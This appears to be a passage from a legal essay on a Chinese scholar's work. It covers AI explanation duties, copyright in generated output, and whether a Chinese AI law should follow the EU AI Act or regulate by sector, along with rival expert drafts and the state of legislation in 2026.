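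Other writers have tried to define the settings further. Liu Ye (2023), in *揭开“算法的面纱”* ("Lifting the 'veil of the algorithm'"), distinguishes notifying the person affected from disclosing to the public and filing with the authorities, and applies these methods to medicine, recommendations and finance. A second commentary translated by CSIS proposes varying supervision by the type and severity of harm. Such categories help companies whose products fit only one. But a company that uses the same model to recommend goods and offer credit would have to work out which duties apply to each use, and might have to revise its compliance procedures whenever it added a feature.

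Courts have a similar problem even under a general rule. Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen, who both work at a district court in Shanghai, criticise the PIPL's provision on explanations as vague in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* (2024), and say that courts lack consistent standards for reviewing explanations. They propose that judges ask in turn whether the decision had a major effect, whether the explanation's content was lawful and reasonable, whether it was detailed enough for the setting, and what civil liability follows. Judges would always ask these questions in the same order, though the amount of detail a company owes would depend on the setting. This seems a sensible way to apply Ding's idea in court, since a company would at least know what it had to prove.

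The Hangzhou Internet Court and researchers from China University of Political Science and Law also recommend context-based governance, among other measures, in Chen Zengbao and Zhang Linghan's *算法技术的法律规制* (2024). But courts can clarify the standards only if people bring cases. *China* (2026), a country report on automated decisions by public bodies, says that the PIPL's rights to an explanation and to refuse fully automated decisions also bind state bodies. It calls implementation the biggest challenge and reports that no citizen has yet brought such a case to court. So, at least for public bodies, legislators and regulators would have to provide most of the certainty that Ding's approach needs.

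## Copyright in AI output and the design of a Chinese AI law

Two of Ding's papers extend the case-by-case approach to generative AI. One, from 2023, is about who should own the text and pictures these systems produce. The other, from 2024, is about how far a Chinese AI law should follow the European Union's.

### Free training, free output

Companies train systems such as ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan on huge collections of text, much of it copyrighted. In *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright*, Ding argues that the legal status of AI output should depend on whether training on protected works is fair use, which requires no permission from the copyright owner. If it is, the output should belong to the public domain, where anyone may copy it. The law could still give it lesser protection through unfair competition rules or a sui generis right, created specially for such output.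 If training is not fair use, AI companies should receive the economic rights in copyright, such as the right to license copies.

The most likely rationale is reciprocity. Suppose a company trains a model on a million novels. If it paid the novelists nothing, they and everyone else can at least reuse the stories the model writes. If it had to buy licences, it can recover some of the cost by charging for the stories. The lesser protection would matter in the first case, because without it a rival could copy the company's output wholesale and sell it.

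The rule would be hard to apply to individual outputs. A developer may train the same model on licensed books, books out of copyright and pages copied from the web, and nobody can say which of them a given sentence came from. The rule makes more sense as advice to a legislature choosing one regime for the whole industry.

It is doubtful that AI companies need the second half of the bargain. In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026), Wan Yong and Li Yalan, two of Ding's colleagues at Renmin's law school, argue that copyright law only has to keep the AI industry running normally, and that extra incentives would discourage individual creators. On this view, a licence fee is a cost like electricity, which a company can recover through subscriptions. That seems right for a chatbot company, but less so for one whose business is selling the pictures its model makes.

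Ding's proposal pairs free use of works for training with free use of the output, and paid training with protected output. The other two combinations also have supporters. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, would compensate the people whose work trains the models but leave most output unprotected. Copyright would cover only compilations that someone makes by selecting and arranging AI output, and others could use even those under a statutory licence.

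*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law by seven Chinese experts (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), proposes the opposite combination. Under Article 24, developers could train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the new use differs from the data's original purpose, does not affect its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. They would only have to mark the source conspicuously. Article 23 also protects the intellectual property people gain by creating with AI. Ding would presumably object that the AI industry and its customers get free material and rights in the output, while authors get only a credit.

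Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, one of the drafters, gives the industry's side in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a set of short essays by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024). Cheng reports that Chinese developers mostly train on foreign open-source datasets, because domestic ones lag behind and copyright prevents them from using good commercial databases. This is a reason to loosen the rules on training, but not a reason to protect the output.

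Chinese courts have meanwhile focused on the user's contribution. In the case Cao treats as the landmark, a user generated a picture with prompts, then revised it several times with further prompts and settings. The court found the user's contribution original and held that copyright could protect the picture. On that reasoning, the rights belong to the user regardless of what the developer paid for its training data, whereas Ding would give them to the developer.

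The courts rely on an analogy with photography, in which a person conceives the picture and a machine records it. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, notes that a camera records the scene mechanically, while a generative system converts the idea with some autonomy. Zhang Jinping would therefore protect a picture only if the user's reasonable control made their conception an effective cause of the result, and would require a record of the process as proof. Wan and Li are also wary of equating long instructions with originality.

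### The "romantic author" and the company's name

Ding thinks copyright law should abandon the idea of the "romantic author", a lone genius whose work expresses a unique personality. Traditional theory relies on subjective creativity and a sharp division between people and computers. Ding thinks both were open to dispute even before AI, since novelists borrow plots and photographers use autofocus, and that both are now untenable.

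Instead of this theory, Ding proposes treating copyright as a set of modules with different functions and applying to AI output only those that are useful there. For instance, a legislature could let a company license copies of AI output without giving it the author's right to object to distortions, because that right protects a person's attachment to their work.

Critics say this caricatures authorship. *驳人工智能的作者身份论* ("Refuting the authorship theory of artificial intelligence", 2024) argues that the author in copyright law is more than a romantic projection, because an author is the source of a work and takes part in a social exchange of meaning, which an AI system cannot do. This is a good reason not to call a program an author, but it does not defeat Ding's proposal, which would give rights to companies. The objection is stronger against Ding's attribution rules, because a company's name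 on a poem does not lead the reader to anyone who meant the words.

Ding proposes two rules for signing AI output. The company whose system produced the output would initially hold the right to put its name on it, which would give the company a reason to protect its reputation. If the output carries a high risk to the public, such as a realistic fake video of a bank run, public law would require the company to sign it. Ding thus uses private law to reward the company and public law to address the danger, much as in the earlier work on personal information. A required signature would show which company's system made the video but not who ordered it, so investigators would still need the company's records.

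### The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act

Ding translated the EU's entire AI Act into Chinese by August 2024 and knows it in detail. The translator's note lists a bachelor's degree in electronic and communication engineering from Sun Yat-sen University and doctorates in law from both Peking University and Yale, which clears up which degree Ding took at Peking. The engineering degree makes Ding's later turn to technology less surprising.

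The EU's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024. Lin Ching-fu (2025), in *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, calls it the first comprehensive statute on AI and expects it to influence rules well beyond Europe. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk", 2024), Ding argues against China simply copying the Act.

Ding finds that the Act covers both product risk, such as a surgical robot injuring a patient, and risk to fundamental rights, such as a hiring program rejecting people because of their sex. The Act also sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, it bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, must meet requirements on data, records and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act imposes almost no duties for minimal-risk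 systems, such as spam filters. General-purpose models have separate rules.

Ding considers the division into product risk and rights risk reasonable but sees a tension in it. The robot example suggests why. Engineers can test before sale whether the robot's arm stops where it should, and the result will hold in most hospitals. Whether a hiring program treats people unfairly depends much more on the employer, the job and the applicants, so engineers can learn less by testing it before sale.

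Ding calls the Act's risk grading unscientific and rigid. A program that helps a café choose its summer staff falls into the same category as one that screens applicants to a national civil service, although a mistake in the second affects far more people. The Act does allow some flexibility. For example, a listed system can escape the high-risk level if it only performs a narrow procedural task, and the European Commission can amend the list. But these are exceptions to categories that legislators fixed in advance, and Ding objects to starting from such categories. Ding also objects to the special rules for generative AI and large models, and traces all these faults to the wish to regulate AI uniformly.

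### Ding's alternative

Ding proposes that China supervise AI by industry and sector, through existing legal relationships. The law would regulate whoever deploys a system, or the product that contains it. For example, if a hospital used a diagnostic program built on a general-purpose model, health regulators would treat the program as a medical product, and the hospital would owe its patients the duties it already owes them. The model's developer would mostly regulate itself, and the state would intervene only on limited matters such as national security and major public safety.

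Ding also treats companies and public authorities differently. Tort law would deal with harm from companies' AI after it happens. Public authorities would presumably face more rules in advance, because they can compel people and because few people sue them, as the lack of court cases about automated decisions by Chinese state bodies suggests.

The reliance on tort is surprising because in 2018 Ding thought it a poor remedy for misuse of data, which can result from several companies each taking a step that looks harmless. AI raises the same problem. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer ruinous advice, the fault may lie in the bank's instructions, the software built around the model or the model itself, and the customer can't see any of these. Tort works better when a delivery robot knocks somebody down. Ding returned to liability in the January 2025 article on tort law.

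AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, make the problem of proof worse. Chen Bin (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, reports that Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, has called for rules on agents' identity, authorisation and records. Without a record of who authorised an agent's purchase, a court would struggle to decide who was responsible for it. So even a system that assigns liability afterwards must impose some duties beforehand, including some on the developers who build the record-keeping.

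### Should developers have duties too?

The best reason to regulate developers directly is that some faults are easiest to find and repair where the model is made. Thousands of businesses may build on one model, and hardly any of them can examine how its developer trained it. Ding puts the duties on these businesses because they know the setting in which they use it.

Article 34 of an earlier draft law by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, translated by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would require a provider that suffers a security incident to tell the developer. If the developer found that the problem arose during development, it would have to warn the other providers and suspend the product until it had fixed the problem. Under Ding's plan, developers would do this voluntarily unless the incident threatened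 national security or major public safety. Developers have commercial reasons to repair a flaw but also to avoid disclosing it.

Han Xuzhi, who helped write the scholars' draft of 2024, wants the law to cover the whole chain from development to use. Han notes in Yang and colleagues that China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws already regulate the whole process. But Han would exempt pure scientific research and free open-source models, because those who release a model openly cannot really control what others do with it. This concession supports Ding's position a little, but Han's reason for it applies only weakly to a developer that sells access to its model, since such a developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off.

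Ding does accept state regulation of model providers for the gravest dangers. The abstract refers to national security and major public safety without listing particular threats. On an ordinary reading, the phrase would cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. It could also cover a system that escaped human control, which *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, mentions among the public's worries. Compensation afterwards would be little use in any of these cases, because the damage could exceed anything the company could pay.

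Regulators would then need a way to tell which models belong in the exception. They can learn little from the setting, because the same model may answer customers' questions in one place and help an attacker in another. They would have to test what the model can do, preferably before its release. Li's suggestion that the law identify risk by both setting and capability seems better than a rule based on setting alone, and Ding could adopt it without giving up much of his position.

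### The scholars' drafts

The scholars' draft already uses capability in this way to help define "critical AI". Zhang Linghan, the first-named drafter, explains in Yang and colleagues that this category includes AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra duties to assess and disclose risks and to prepare for emergencies. Other developers would have lighter duties. Anyone who builds on a foundation model would bear the legal responsibility, but the model's provider would still owe appropriate care.

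The difference from Ding's position is smaller than the phrase "general AI law" suggests, because Zheng Zhifeng, another drafter, lists nine settings with their own provisions, including courts, medicine, news and self-driving cars. But some rights would apply in every setting. Under Article 35 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues, anyone whose interests an AI product may significantly affect could demand an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI and have it made again with human participation. Ding isn't among the seven drafters listed.

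The Academy's Model Law is further from Ding's position. It would require a permit to develop or provide any AI product or service on a state "negative list". According to DigiChina's translation, an applicant would need a Chinese legal entity, a Chinese citizen in charge, safety controls and emergency plans. Officials would normally decide within 45 days of accepting a complete application. Developers would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risk, which could be a heavy burden for anyone who updates a model every few weeks.

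The first version required a filing with the authorities for every product not on the list. Zhou Hui said in 2024 that under version 2.0, only providers with enough users would have to file, and developers who only do research and development on unlisted products would not. Ding might accept a permit system if the list contained only models that threaten national security or public safety. The first version also allows officials to base the list on AI's economic importance, which would go well beyond Ding's exception.

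In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) suggest a compromise statute with a general part and specific parts, a clear minimum safety standard, and controls that regulators adjust to the setting. This would keep most of what Ding wants while giving companies one place to find the basic rules.

### Where the legislation stands

China still had no general AI law in early November 2026. In 2023 the State Council had planned to submit a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. On 11 May 2026 it promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, as Chen Lei (2026) reports in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, a *Legal Daily* interview with two legal scholars. The Standing Committee's own plan, published the same day, was more cautious. Under that plan, the responsible bodies should proceed with research and drafting,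 and the committee would review the result when circumstances allowed, with no date set.

"Comprehensive legislation" can proceed in stages. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, one of the two scholars interviewed, says that China is first making rules for particular fields and will pass a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argues, much as Ding does, that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a general law may end up as vague principles. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, wants the legislation to focus on a framework that settles which values matter and who decides what. Neither scholar mentions Ding in the interview, so Zhi's agreement with him is not evidence of influence.

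Even Zhang Linghan, who led the scholars' draft, described China's approach in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) as a pattern of rapid, targeted responses rather than a single overarching law. In April 2026, an official of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission also signalled a tailored approach, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

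Pressure for a general law has still continued, and Phoebe Zhang (2026), in *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws*, links it to the growing number of disputes. The Supreme People's Court has issued guidelines on AI, which China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026) covered in September. Li Shuguang called for a basic AI law the same month, and in October Zhejiang University published its own expert draft. According to 财新网's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

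Officials have been less specific. On 31 July the technology site IT之家 reported in a headline that the state planning agency had promised to speed up the AI Law, but the remarks in the article were about monitoring risks, preparing for emergencies and keeping AI under human direction. On 2 November *Beijing News* reported that Yang Xiangbin, head of the Justice Ministry's public legal services bureau, had told a conference that China should move ahead with AI legislation.
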